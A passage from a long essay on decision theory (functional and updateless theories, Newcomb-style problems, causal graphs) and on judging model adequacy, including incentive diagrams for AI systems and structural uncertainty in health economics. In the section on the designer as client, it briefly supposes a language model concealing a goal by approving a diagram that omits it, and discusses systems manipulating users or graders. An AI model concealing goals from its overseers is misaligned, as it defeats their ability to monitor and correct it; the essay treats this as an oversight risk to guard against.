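They concede that updateless theory has the harder task, because it must also recognize the agent's algorithm when it is rewritten in another programming language. The theory must also handle inexact copies. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and mutual defection earns each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the agent's choice carries over to the opponent, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the opponent instead cooperates with some fixed probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1. The answer again depends on whether the programmer makes the opponent's code depend on *S*.

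MacAskill also describes predictors who don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. One might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. A world program for this case would base the prediction on nationality and never call *S*, so two-boxing would win. But cases range continuously from a crude statistical cue to a full simulation, and MacAskill finds it implausible that the right choice should change somewhere along that range. He reports that Demski suggested accepting two-boxing when the predictor uses only such cues. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of the theory's appeal, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

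Academic philosophers have been skeptical of functional decision theory more generally. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says he thinks the theory is wrong and recounts refereeing a paper on it that a philosophy journal rejected. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, focuses on the theory's need for an account of counterpossibles, which are claims about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. The theory needs this account because a deterministic algorithm has only one possible output for a given input, so supposing a different output means supposing a contradiction. The theory's proponents admit that they don't have a satisfactory account.

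Soares and Fallenstein tried to avoid the need to identify copies. Their agent takes its own code and the code of the whole world as input, then searches for proofs that a certain action implies a certain outcome, starting with the best outcomes. Against an identical opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, it finds no proof that any action leads to a payoff of 3, but it finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates. The agent would also one-box in Drescher's program if `old_copy` contained the agent's own code, because the proof would connect the agent to `old_copy`.

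The method fails if the search can prove that an algorithm never takes some action, because assuming that it does take the action is then false, and a false assumption implies everything. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an algorithm that always picks "low" when "high" would be best. Because the algorithm never picks "medium", the search might find a proof that "medium" leads to the top outcome and recommend it. This doesn't happen when the search procedure evaluates itself, but the procedure would need unlimited computing power, and the method doesn't yet handle chance.

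### Which agents fit the problem

MacAskill's main counterexample to functional decision theory shows how much can depend on a single input. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill the agent if it takes that box, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box despite the bomb, which MacAskill considers absurd.

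A commenter pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, the program calls `S("no bomb")` to make the prediction. The best policy is then to go left when there is no bomb and right when there is one, since a bomb can only be there if the predictor made a mistake. If the simulated agent sees a bomb, the program calls `S("bomb")`. The best policy in expectation is then to go left even when there is a bomb, because this policy keeps the bomb out of the box and saves the $100 in all but one in a trillion trillion cases.

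Demski replied to MacAskill that nobody should state a decision problem without a well-specified way of putting agents into it. He later formalized this by defining a decision-point as an agent's beliefs, preferences and available actions at one moment, and a decision procedure as a function from decision-points to actions. A decision problem is then a possibly random function from decision procedures to worlds. It can call the procedure at several decision-points, including ones that a predictor only imagines, but it can't read the procedure's source code. This excludes a problem that pays a dollar if the agent's code, read as a number, is prime.

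The definition lets us check whether a procedure fits a problem, and Demski proposes two versions of the check. One, observation calibration, requires the beliefs that the problem gives the agent to match the true probabilities given what the agent observes, when that agent is in the problem. The condition doesn't apply to observations with zero probability. The transparent boxes problem passes this check for any procedure. For example, an agent that two-boxes never sees a full box if the predictor is perfect, so its beliefs on seeing one can't fail the check.

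Another standard example, the Smoking Lesion, fails this test. A lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Under causal decision theory, anyone who enjoys smoking should smoke. But if agents who follow the theory all smoke, with or without the lesion, smoking isn't evidence of a lesion among them. Either the statistics in the story are false or they don't apply to these agents. Demski concludes that it is unfair to criticize a theory for its recommendation in a problem its followers can't face.

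The other version, subjective-state calibration, requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate in every call where it holds them, including imaginary ones. The usual transparent-box problem fails this requirement because the predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing a full box even when the box turns out to be empty. The problem meets the requirement if the agent instead believes only that the box appears full and that the agent itself might be part of the predictor's reasoning. An agent that updates on its observations then has the information it needs to one-box.

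Demski leans toward observation calibration over subjective-state calibration because it seems more general, though he acknowledges that the two may prove equally expressive. Observation calibration allows the cases in which updateless agents outperform others, while subjective-state calibration favors agents that update.

Calibration also suggests an answer to Drescher. Suppose the agent believes that the predictor has predicted its choice correctly. In Dai's program that belief is true for both one-boxers and two-boxers, but in Drescher's it is true only for agents that respond as `old_copy` does. Demski holds that a problem allows a meaningful comparison between two procedures if it is calibrated for both. Only Dai's program meets that condition here, which gives us a reason to prefer it without deciding whether two computations are the same.

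A causal theorist can reply that comparing procedures is different from judging a particular choice. MacAskill thinks that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Demski rejects this division because an agent's decisions normally serve a shared purpose, and good advice shouldn't make them conflict.

Requiring calibration also has drawbacks. The philosopher David Lewis argued that decision theory should also advise people who lack full self-knowledge, and such people may well have miscalibrated beliefs about what they will do. Real agents can be badly mistaken, and Demski regards calibration as a stand-in for a theory of how they learn. Calibration also creates a problem for evidential decision theory, because a calibrated agent gives zero probability to actions it won't take and so can't calculate what they would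 be evidence for. One remedy is to assume that the agent takes every action with some tiny probability. Updateless decision theory also requires the agent to bring its own prior probabilities to the problem.

### The same choice drawn as arrows

MacDermott and colleagues represent these problems with mechanized causal graphs, in which the agent's decision rule has its own node. For the transparent boxes, the arrows are:

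- decision rule → decision
- decision rule → predictor's mechanism → prediction
- prediction ⇢ decision
- prediction → utility
- decision → utility

The arrow from the decision rule to the predictor's mechanism represents the same dependence as calling *S* to make the prediction. Without that arrow, the graph corresponds to Drescher's program.

Even with the arrow in place, the choice depends on whether the agent compares decisions with its observation held fixed or compares decision rules without fixing it. If it compares decisions after seeing a full box, only the direct arrow from decision to utility matters, and two-boxing has the higher expected utility. Comparing decision rules brings in the path through the prediction as well, which favors one-boxing. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, agents that would two-box average $11,000 and agents that would one-box average $990,010.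 MacDermott and colleagues point out that even a causal decision theorist would accept a binding commitment to one-box if offered one in advance.

Their taxonomy includes the following theories, where *D* is the decision and $\tilde D$ the decision rule:

| Theory | What the agent maximizes | Newcomb, opaque large box | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
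| Causal | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D), \text{observations}]$ | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Evidential | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid D, \text{observations}]$ | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\tilde D)]$, physical causes | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Updateless evidential | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \tilde D]$ | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Functional | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\tilde D)]$, logical causes | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

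The twin in the last column has the same source code as the agent. If intervening on the agent's decision rule means changing the result of compiling that code on one machine, the twin's rule stays the same. The graph then has the code as a common cause, with an arrow to each rule. If the intervention means changing how the code compiles everywhere, the graph has an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's. Updateless causal decision theory and functional decision theory use the same formula and disagree here only because they use different graphs.

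Drawing the graph also shows that one version of the transparent boxes problem is badly posed. Suppose the predictor forecasts the agent's actual decision rather than its response to a full box. The decision and the prediction then depend on each other, so the graph contains a loop. An agent that one-boxes only when the large box is empty would make every prediction wrong. MacDermott and colleagues therefore require accurate predictions to depend on the agent's decision rule.

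MacDermott and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem of logical dependence. An experimenter could measure the effect of a physical change by randomly assigning decision rules to agents, but nobody knows, even in principle, how to measure what would happen if a piece of code had a different logical output. Updateless evidential decision theory avoids this difficulty because it requires only correlations between decision rules and outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, since the two seem to give different answers only on problems, such as the Smoking Lesion, that may not be well defined.

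## Judging whether the model is good enough for the decision

A modeler can always split another node, question another arrow or rewrite the world program, so every analysis stops with some choices still open to challenge. Decision analysts face the same problem when they advise companies and governments. Many of them ask whether a model is good enough for a particular decision rather than trying to make it right in every respect.

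In *A theory of requisite decision models*, Phillips (1984) calls a model "requisite" if its form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. The term is unrelated to requisite observations.

### The board that said no for 11 months

In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, Phillips (2025) retells an early case that led him to the idea. The managing director of a British manufacturer wanted to make the company's best-selling product safer. The product had nearly killed a user, and he feared the government would ban it. It also brought in 70% of the company's revenue, and a new technology threatened to make it obsolete. Over 11 months, the board rejected his proposals 11 times.

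Phillips interviewed the sales, finance and production managers and drew a decision tree with two options, changing the design or keeping it. The tree branched on when the threat from the new technology would become evident, when the company's own new technology would be ready, and how well the redesigned product would sell. The director saw a draft and remembered that an earlier product launch had gone badly, so Phillips added a branch for whether this launch would be clear or troubled. The final tree had 20 paths for the new product and 30 for the old one.

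The new product had an expected value of £81.6 million and the old one £77.2 million. A clear launch had a probability of 0.6 and was worth £88.8 million, so a troubled launch must have been worth £70.8 million, less than keeping the old product.

At the next meeting, three board members disputed some of the numbers, and Phillips entered their figures into the tree. The old product came out ahead only if he made all three members' changes together. No one on the board accepted all three, so the board approved the new product that day. The members still disagreed about the inputs, but they had learned that this didn't affect the choice.

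The result was robust only to the changes that board members had proposed. On the same figures, the old product would have been the better choice if the chance of a clear launch had been below about 0.36.

### Using unease to find what is missing

In Phillips's theory, analysts build the model with the people who own the problem. When a result makes someone uneasy, the group looks for the reason and revises the model. They also vary the inputs to see what changes, which often gives people new ideas about the problem. The model is requisite when no new ideas arise.

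Phillips later added another sign, that the decision-maker no longer feels uneasy about what to do. He got the idea from Robb Wilmot, who ran Britain's largest computer company in the early 1980s and had £200 million to spend on developing alternatives to mainframes. A few days after Wilmot and his managers had built a model, he visited Phillips to try other assumptions. After several attempts, Wilmot told Phillips to close the computer because he now knew what to do.

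Unease about a model can expose a mistake in its structure as well as in its numbers. Phillips helped a healthcare company compare chemicals that make MRI scans clearer. The experts couldn't agree on how to weigh the benefits and risks, so he asked them to consider a typical patient. They then agreed on a set of weights, and he was ready to stop, but the experts objected that the model wouldn't apply to many of their patients. Phillips realized that he had borrowed the idea of a typical patient from his work with drug regulators, who make decisions about whole populations. The group replaced the typical patient with eight types of patient, each with its own weights.

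Phillips insists that the client owns both the problem and the solution, and that an analyst should never tell the client what to do. He describes a company that had paid consultants to interview its staff, build a model elsewhere and present the best option. The company felt the consultants had missed the real problem. Its managers then built a model with Phillips and chose to refurbish a factory instead of building a new one.

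### Standards for people who did not build the model

Phillips's clients help build the models they judge. But *Decision-Aiding Models* (Gass, 1983) deals with government policy, where users often have to rely on a model somebody else built. Gass emphasized that the analyst should give users the information they need to decide whether and how to use the model.

Gass divided validity into several parts, which Lane (1995) summarizes in *The Folding Star*. The last column of this table applies these parts to incentive diagrams.

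| Kind of validity | Question about a model | Question about an incentive diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Does it reasonably represent how the system works? | Are the nodes, labels and arrows right? |
| Replicative | Does it match existing data? | Does it fit the behavior of earlier versions of the system? |
| Data | Are the data accurate? | Do the logs or surveys behind an arrow measure the right thing? |
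| Logical-mathematical | Did the modeler implement it correctly? | Did the analyst apply the path criteria correctly? |
| Predictive | Does it match data that arrive later? | Does the trained system behave as expected in new tests? |
| Sensitivity | Do its recommendations survive changes to the parameters? | Does the finding depend on particular numbers? |
| Implementation | Does the real system respond as the model indicates? | Does removing a path also remove the behavior? |
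| Dynamic | Can people easily update and review it? | Can the analyst redraw it after engineers retrain the system? |

Incentive analysis does unusually well on sensitivity, because a finding of "no incentive" holds for every set of numbers that fits the graph. The experiments with MONA, the myopic training method, provide some evidence on prediction and implementation. The theorems assume the graph's structure, so they provide no evidence on the first row.

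A good fit to past data doesn't show that a model's structure is correct either. Lane points out that a model can fit well even if its causal relationships are implausible. It can also fit well while omitting a feedback loop that had little effect during the period observed but becomes important later. For example, a diagram with no path through users' opinions might fit a recommender's early logs well if the system hadn't yet found any posts that change opinions.

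In *Validation*, Gass and Harris (2001) distinguish face validity from predictive validity. Analysts assess face validity by checking the assumptions and data for consistency and asking experts to review the results. They assess predictive validity by comparing the model's predictions with events they didn't use to build it. A group that stops revising its model when it has no new ideas has tested something close to face validity.

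In *What is an Adequate Model?*, Weil (1983), a consultant, rejects any fixed standard of adequacy, such as a minimum correlation with past data. He applies the idea of value of information to models and argues that, beyond some point, further improvements cost more than they are worth. He asks whether a model's cost suits the stakes, whether the model is specific enough to act on, whether managers trust it enough to do so, and whether the decisions and outcomes it indicates are correct.

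Weil compares two models that he helped build for the same life insurance business. In 1975, the managers wanted to understand why growth wasn't producing profits. The model built that year had about 600 variables and explained the growth and profits of one group of products in terms of many internal causes. In 1980, the managers wanted to refine a marketing plan. That year's model had about 1,000 variables and covered all the products, but it took more factors as given, such as how long customers kept their policies. Weil considers both models adequate, although neither would have served the other's purpose.

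### Small worlds and what refinement can change

A model that suits its purpose may still lead to a decision that a more detailed model would reverse. The statistician Leonard Savage, who founded modern Bayesian decision theory in 1954, worried about this. His theory shows that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if they assigned probabilities to events and maximized expected utility. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a "small world", where people can examine the implications of everything they might learn before they make a choice.

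Savage expected people to start with snap judgments, look for inconsistencies and revise. He revised his own answers when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that some of them conflicted. This resembles Phillips's use of unease, but Binmore stresses that it makes beliefs consistent without necessarily making them accurate. Physicists still use both quantum theory and relativity, which contradict each other where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain.

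The manufacturer's tree shows when advice survives refinement. Suppose a coarse model has a single state *s* that a finer model divides into several possibilities *t*. The coarse model will rank the options in the same way if the value it gives each option *a* is already the right average:

$$v(a,s)=\sum_{t\in s}P(t\mid s,a)\,v(a,t)$$

The expected value of launching the new product is 0.6 × 88.8 + 0.4 × 70.8 = £81.6 million. A modeler who had judged the product to be worth £81.6 million overall would have given the same advice without the extra branch. But a modeler who considered only a clear launch would have used £88.8 million and put the new product's advantage at £11.6 million instead of £4.4 million. The advice would still have been right, but only because a clear launch was fairly likely. If the probability of a clear launch had been 0.3, the new product would have been worth £76.2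 million, and adding the branch would have reversed the choice.

The extra branch also showed the director how much depended on the launch, so he could now consider spending money to make a clear launch more likely.

If a correct causal influence diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive, splitting a merged node can't bring that incentive back. Decision trees have no such guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover possibilities that the modeler never considered.

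Binmore explains why such possibilities are hard to handle. Suppose you think *E* is more likely than *F*, and you then learn something that is compatible with all the ways either could happen. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating probabilities, you divide both probabilities by the same number, so *E* stays more likely. Binmore argues that in a large world you might reasonably reverse your judgment, because the news could make you think through implications you had never examined. Similarly, an analyst who learns that engineers fitted a recommender's click predictor to logs has to reconsider the diagram itself, because it had no node or arrow for this possibility.

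### The designer as the client

Phillips's clients could object that a model didn't describe their problem, but a recommender system can't object to a diagram that gives it the wrong utility node. A language model could comment on a diagram of itself, but one trying to conceal a goal would have a reason to approve a diagram that left the goal out.

A requisite incentive diagram must therefore serve a decision made by someone other than the agent, most obviously the designer. Everitt and colleagues explicitly take the perspective of an agent designer. The designer can deploy the system, change its objective, monitor it or abandon it. In an influence diagram of this choice, deployment would be the decision node and the system's behavior a chance node. The separate diagram of the system's incentives would help the designer estimate how the system will behave.

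How good the incentive diagram has to be depends on the designer's options. To choose which variables to monitor, a designer needs a list of those the system might benefit from influencing. An unnecessary entry only means monitoring one more variable than needed. But a designer who deploys without monitoring because the diagram shows no path to users' opinions is assuming that no arrow that would complete such a path was wrongly left out.

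We can apply Weil's standard to this choice with some invented numbers. A company gains 10 if it deploys a recommender that leaves users' opinions alone, and 0 if it doesn't deploy. Its diagram rules out an incentive to manipulate users, but the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the diagram is wrong and the system will manipulate them. A perfect test would let the company deploy only a safe system, for an expected gain of 9. The most the company should pay for such a test depends on the loss from manipulation:

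| Loss from manipulation | Expected value of deploying now | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | deploy | 0.1 |
| 40 | 5 | deploy | 4 |
| 400 | −31 | don't deploy | 9 |

The diagram is the same in each row. It is good enough in the first row unless a test is very cheap, but in the others the company has reason to investigate further.

French (2015), in *Cynefin*, describes modeling as moving from the real world to a small one and then back. Moving back always adds uncertainty, because the model is imperfect and may have left out something relevant. French complains that many authors treat a 95% confidence interval as if it covered every source of error, and that policymakers can trust a model too much. People can easily make the same mistake with a proof that a graph admits no incentive, because the proof doesn't show that the graph is accurate.

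Treating the designer as the client also raises the question of whose losses count. If users lose 40 from manipulation but the company loses only 1, the company will use the first row of the table and find its diagram good enough, while its users would want a further test. Phillips's manufacturer had a similar conflict of interest, since its customers were the ones who risked injury, but the threat of a ban gave the company a reason to care about that risk.

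Phillips says that a model is more likely to be adequate if its builders hold a variety of views. He describes a British committee that compared ways of managing radioactive waste. Experts scored the options, but the committee took the weights on the criteria from groups that included local governments, campaigning organizations and members of the public. A company could similarly ask users or a regulator how bad manipulation would be, and let them challenge the diagram.

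Even with the right people involved, a group's agreement does less to make an incentive diagram accurate than to make a business plan succeed. Phillips describes the aim of a requisite model as helping to create a future, and managers who agree on a launch can work to make it succeed. Engineers can also work to make a system match some of the arrows they draw or omit. If their diagram assumes that the agent can't alter its reward function, they can try to isolate that function. But they can't make users immune to polarizing posts by agreeing that they are. So although the designer's decision determines how much detail and confidence the diagram needs, its accuracy depends on how the system and its users behave.

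### When relief is misleading

Relief from unease would be a useful test of a model if people felt uneasy mainly when the model was wrong. Phillips's cases offer some evidence that they do. The director's memory of a bad launch and the experts' complaint about the average patient both revealed real omissions.

The process can also change the minds of people who began with firm views. One member of the radioactive waste committee, a former chair of Greenpeace UK, had said he would never allow deep disposal, because all rock has cracks through which radiation would eventually escape. He came to support it because he concluded the other options were worse. Scores less favorable to deep disposal narrowed its lead but didn't reverse the result.

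But these are cases from Phillips's own practice, and he judges them largely by whether people agreed on what to do next. He still doesn't know what Wilmot decided, and he says this doesn't matter. That is reasonable if the aim was to help Wilmot think, but it means the case can't show whether the model was accurate.

The manufacturer's board could also have agreed on the wrong choice. Suppose each of the three objectors was the best judge of the figures they disputed, and each had an independent 80% chance of being right. The chance that all three were right would then be 0.8³, or about 51%. If they were all right, the old product was better, even though nobody on the board believed all the figures that led to that conclusion.

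A mistake in the use of the tree also went unnoticed and caused no unease. The director asked whether he could justify spending up to £11.6 million, the difference between a clear launch and the old product, to guarantee a clear launch. Phillips said yes, and he repeats the answer in 2025. But the new product was already worth £81.6 million without the guarantee, so the guarantee added only £7.2 million in expected value, and spending more than that would have been worse than launching without it. The mistake may have done no harm, because the director expected to get close to a guarantee for less than half of the £11.6 million.

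People can also feel uneasy about a model that is right. When Weil returned to the insurer, someone there told him that the 1975 model had been "even more correct than we were willing to accept at the time". The managers had come to trust it partly because its forecasts of sales and profits were much more accurate than those from conventional methods.

Agreement matters more when reaching it is the purpose of the model. *An Objective-Based Perspective on Assessment of Model-Supported Policy Processes* (Yücel and van Daalen, 2009) describes mediation models, which help people in a dispute understand one another and need not represent reality closely. In Bhutan, for example, researchers used a role-playing game and then a computer simulation to help villages negotiate over water. The paper distinguishes these from advisory models, which people use to recommend an action after studying its effects.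 An incentive diagram is an advisory model if a company uses it to decide whether to deploy a system.

Unease is an especially weak safeguard when the diagram shows no incentive to manipulate. If an arrow is missing, the designer sees the result they were hoping for, rather than a strange number that someone might question. Phillips's advice to use adversarial argument is therefore particularly valuable here. A company could ask someone who expects the system to manipulate users to look for a missing path, and then test whether the system behaves as that person predicts.

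### What incentive researchers claim for their diagrams

Incentive researchers acknowledge many of these problems. Everitt and colleagues say that their results can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives, and that it is hard to represent relationships that change over time in causal diagrams. The modeler also has to know the causal relationships. They answer that these often follow from a system's design, but present this as only a partial solution.

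A framework that French takes from the management researcher David Snowden helps show the limits of the reply. It separates situations where people understand cause and effect, or could with enough data, from complex ones, where they may be able to explain events only afterward. French places social systems in the complex category and says that almost all the tools of decision and risk analysis assume one of the simpler situations. The arrow from clicks to a recommender's reward belongs to a simpler situation, because engineers wrote the code that connects them, while the arrow from a post to a user's opinion belongs to the complex one.

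Researchers can also use a diagram just to make their assumptions clear. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares a real decision to a gambler's choice in a game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. An incentive diagram likewise compares a trained network to an ideal player with a fixed list of moves, observations and payoffs, and readers can judge whether the comparison is a good one.

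A 2019 paper presented causal influence diagrams of several proposals for building safe AI so that readers could compare their assumptions. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter doubted that this was very useful, because the function inside each node usually contains far more information about a system than the arrows between nodes do. The commenter also thought that the paper divided the proposals into nodes in such different ways that comparing them was misleading. The diagram for one proposal, in which an AI infers a person's preferences from their actions, was a broad outline. The diagram for iterated amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who has help from copies of the model, was much more detailed.

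One of the paper's authors agreed that how much to put in each node was a modeling choice, and said that most of the diagrams had gone through several rounds of splitting and combining nodes. But the author thought the mismatch was in the proposals themselves. The first requires only that the AI somehow infer preferences, while the second specifies how to train the model, and people notice this difference when they try to diagram the two.

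Another commenter challenged a diagram of a question-answering system that earns reward only when no human reads its answer and an automated process scores it. The diagram seemed to show that the system had no incentive to manipulate people, but the commenter asked why the automated process would be immune to manipulation. The author agreed that the argument depended on assuming it was. The commenter also objected to the claim that trained agents appear to optimize the reward function from their training, and the author replied that the paper should probably weaken that claim.

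The first commenter argued that if readers need the text to understand a diagram, the writer should perhaps use the text alone. The author had tried ordinary information-flow diagrams and found them surprisingly hard to make precise. The arrows in a causal influence diagram have a formal meaning, so a reader who disagrees with an arrow can work out exactly which conclusions depend on it.

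## Testing the verdict against alternative structures

A reader who doubts an arrow can redraw the diagram without it and see whether the verdict changes. Structural sensitivity analysis means doing this deliberately, for variables and node types as well as arrows. Ordinary sensitivity analysis changes only a model's numbers, so it can't reveal mistakes in the structure. Redrawing an incentive diagram is usually easy, but thinking of alternatives is harder because people tend to accept whatever structure they see.

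### What people overlook in a diagram

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. It used a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail. The tree grouped reasons a car might not start into six named branches and one for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch caused. Some saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

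Students who noticed the gaps should have given "other" a much larger share, equal to what people with the full tree gave to "other" and the missing branches combined. The experimenters also tested car mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience.

| Group | People | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | none | 7.8% | |
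| Students | 29 | starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | none | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems slightly harsh. When the same three branches were missing, the students moved about 16% of the share that should have gone to "other", and the mechanics moved about 41%. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports the same pattern in later experiments. People who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

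In a follow-up study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of the original paper) also reports that people judged a branch more important when the tree showed it as two separate branches. An incentive diagram might similarly mislead reviewers if it had five nodes for a system's intended effects and one for all the harmful ones.

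Engineers have made comparable omissions in real systems. A single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables were too close together. A diagram that treated the five systems as independent would have omitted the fire as a common cause of failure. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they also encourage people to build on the flood plain, so the average yearly loss can rise. A diagram that ignored this effect would lack an arrow from the safety measure to people's behavior.

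Asking a reviewer whether a finished incentive diagram is missing anything puts the reviewer in much the same position as the students. An explicit reminder that the tree was incomplete did the students little good. Showing reviewers specific alternative diagrams should work better than asking them to imagine some.

### Better numbers in the same structure

Forecasts of AI catastrophe have a similar problem. In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith published a model that multiplies the probabilities of six steps, all of which must happen for a catastrophe to occur. An Effective Altruism Forum contributor with experience in health economics later argued that researchers had put far more effort into the numbers in such models than into their structure. They had refined the numbers with expert surveys, prediction markets and comparisons with biological brains, but had published hardly any alternative structures.

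To show that this mattered, the contributor surveyed people interested in AI risk and entered their average probabilities into a model like Carlsmith's. The model gave a 9.8% risk of a catastrophe from AI that humans had lost control of. The risk fell to 6.7% when the contributor let events happen in different orders, so that researchers might learn to make AI safe before the catastrophe, or some other disaster might come first.

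The typical respondent expected a catastrophe, if there was one, in the mid-2050s and a solution to the safety problem in 2060. In a model that uses only these dates, the solution always arrives too late, although about a fifth of respondents expected the solution to arrive first. The new figure isn't necessarily better, as the contributor acknowledged. The revised model treats making AI safe as a single event that removes all the risk, and some of the probability moved to other disasters.

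Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had objected to a more basic feature of the model. It assumes that several things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when several things may have to go right to prevent one. Suppose there are six steps and each has an 80% chance of happening. The probability of catastrophe is 0.8⁶, or 26%, if catastrophe requires all six steps, and 74% if safety requires all six. Refining the 80% estimates would not reveal this difference.

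### How health economists handle structure

Health economists have worked on this problem for longer, because governments use their models to decide which treatments to fund. *Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models* (Bojke, Claxton and colleagues, 2009) sorts structural questions into four groups: which treatments to compare, which events to include, which statistical methods to use, and what to assume where clinical knowledge is uncertain.

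The answers don't always matter. Bojke and Claxton (2005), in *Characterising Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models*, tried alternative structures in four existing models. In a model of screening for an eye disease, the cost of each additional unit of health for one group of patients ranged only from £12,892 to £16,176. But in one of the four models, changing the structure changed the most cost-effective choice from strategy 1 to strategy 5. Salisbury, Pearce and colleagues, in *Impact of Structural Differences on the Modeled Cost-Effectiveness of Noninvasive Prenatal Testing*, found that different published structures led to different conclusions about whether a prenatal test was worth its cost. They warn that a modeler's choice of structure may inadvertently affect whether a government funds the test.

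The simplest method is scenario analysis, in which the modeler calculates and presents a result for each structure. Bojke, Claxton and colleagues (2006), in *Defining and characterising structural uncertainty in decision analytic models*, object that this leaves the decision-maker to judge which structures are credible. If one scenario favors a treatment and another doesn't, the decision-maker still has to choose between them.

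In model averaging, the modeler gives each structure a weight and averages the results. Keeping only the model that fits the data best overstates how certain the conclusions are. Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009), in *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, applied model averaging to two surgical techniques for repairing an aortic aneurysm. They prefer to base the weights on how well each model predicts new data, since the processes behind a disease are too complex for any of the models to be exactly right.

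A modeler can also represent uncertainty about the structure as a parameter in the model. For example, the modeler can include a disputed arrow and give its strength a probability distribution with some chance of being zero, which amounts to leaving the arrow out. *A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* recommends expanding a model in this way to cover all the structural choices. If there are no data on the new parameter, experts can estimate it, as Bojke, Claxton and Bravo Vergel (2006) propose in *Using Expert Elicitation to Resolve Issues of Structural Uncertainty*.

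The 2009 paper concludes that only this last method can show whether more research on the structure would be worthwhile. That seems too strong. If a modeler has a complete set of alternatives, a probability for each, and the payoff of every option under each, then the value of learning which is right is simple to calculate. The calculation is easy to get wrong, though. *Calculating Expected Value of Information (EVPI) in the Presence of Structural Uncertainty* compares several ways of finding the most that perfect information would be worth in a model of postnatal depression:

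| Method | Value per woman |
|---|---|
| Use only the main structure | £1 |
| Calculate the value within each structure, then average | £8 |
| Follow the main structure's advice, and average what this loses under each structure | £92 |
| Treat the structure as one more uncertain number | £92 |

The £8 figure is too low because each calculation assumes that its own structure is correct, and so leaves out the benefit of discovering which structure is correct.

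Practice lags behind these methods. According to *How Sensitive is Sensitivity Analysis?* (2022), many countries' guidelines for economic evaluations of medicines are vague about model structure. *Decision-analytic models in the economic evaluation of community health worker programmes globally* reviews such models and finds that 59% of authors reported simplifying the structure, while only 8% acknowledged that they hadn't dealt adequately with uncertainty. *Accounting for methodological, structural, and parameter uncertainty in decision-analytic models* does offer guidance, including a step-by-step method and a checklist.

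*Strategies to identify individuals with monogenic diabetes* omits a planned analysis that would have drawn all its model's inputs at random from probability distributions. The researchers dropped it because it couldn't fully capture important uncertainties about the model's structure, and they thought the result would mislead people.

### When averaging over structures helps

In *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, Kaptein (2025) studies models that differ only in the direction of one arrow. For example, a government sees that people who take a job training course are more likely to be employed. The training may help them find work, or people with good prospects may be more likely to sign up. If only the second explanation is true, expanding the course won't increase employment.

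Analysts usually pick the more probable direction and proceed as if it were certain. Averaging instead means choosing the action *a* that minimizes

$$\sum_i P(G_i \mid \text{data})\ \mathbb{E}[L(a, G_i) \mid G_i, \text{data}]$$

where the $G_i$ are the candidate graphs and *L* is the loss from taking the action if that graph is right. This helps most when there is real doubt about the structure, the candidate graphs call for very different actions, and a wrong action is costly. If all the graphs recommend the same action, the decision-maker doesn't need to know which is right.

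Kaptein proves that averaging gives the lowest expected loss if the true structure is among the candidates and the analyst's prior probabilities are correct. The result follows almost directly from the definition of the rule, so its practical value depends on whether those assumptions hold.

The paper also gives an example of averaging failing, but it applies only if the analyst averages the recommended actions. In the example, two structures imply effects in opposite directions, and only a large enough action avoids a penalty. The average of the two recommended actions might then be close to zero, which incurs the penalty under both structures. The rule above averages losses instead, so it never picks an action that does badly under both structures when a better one is available.

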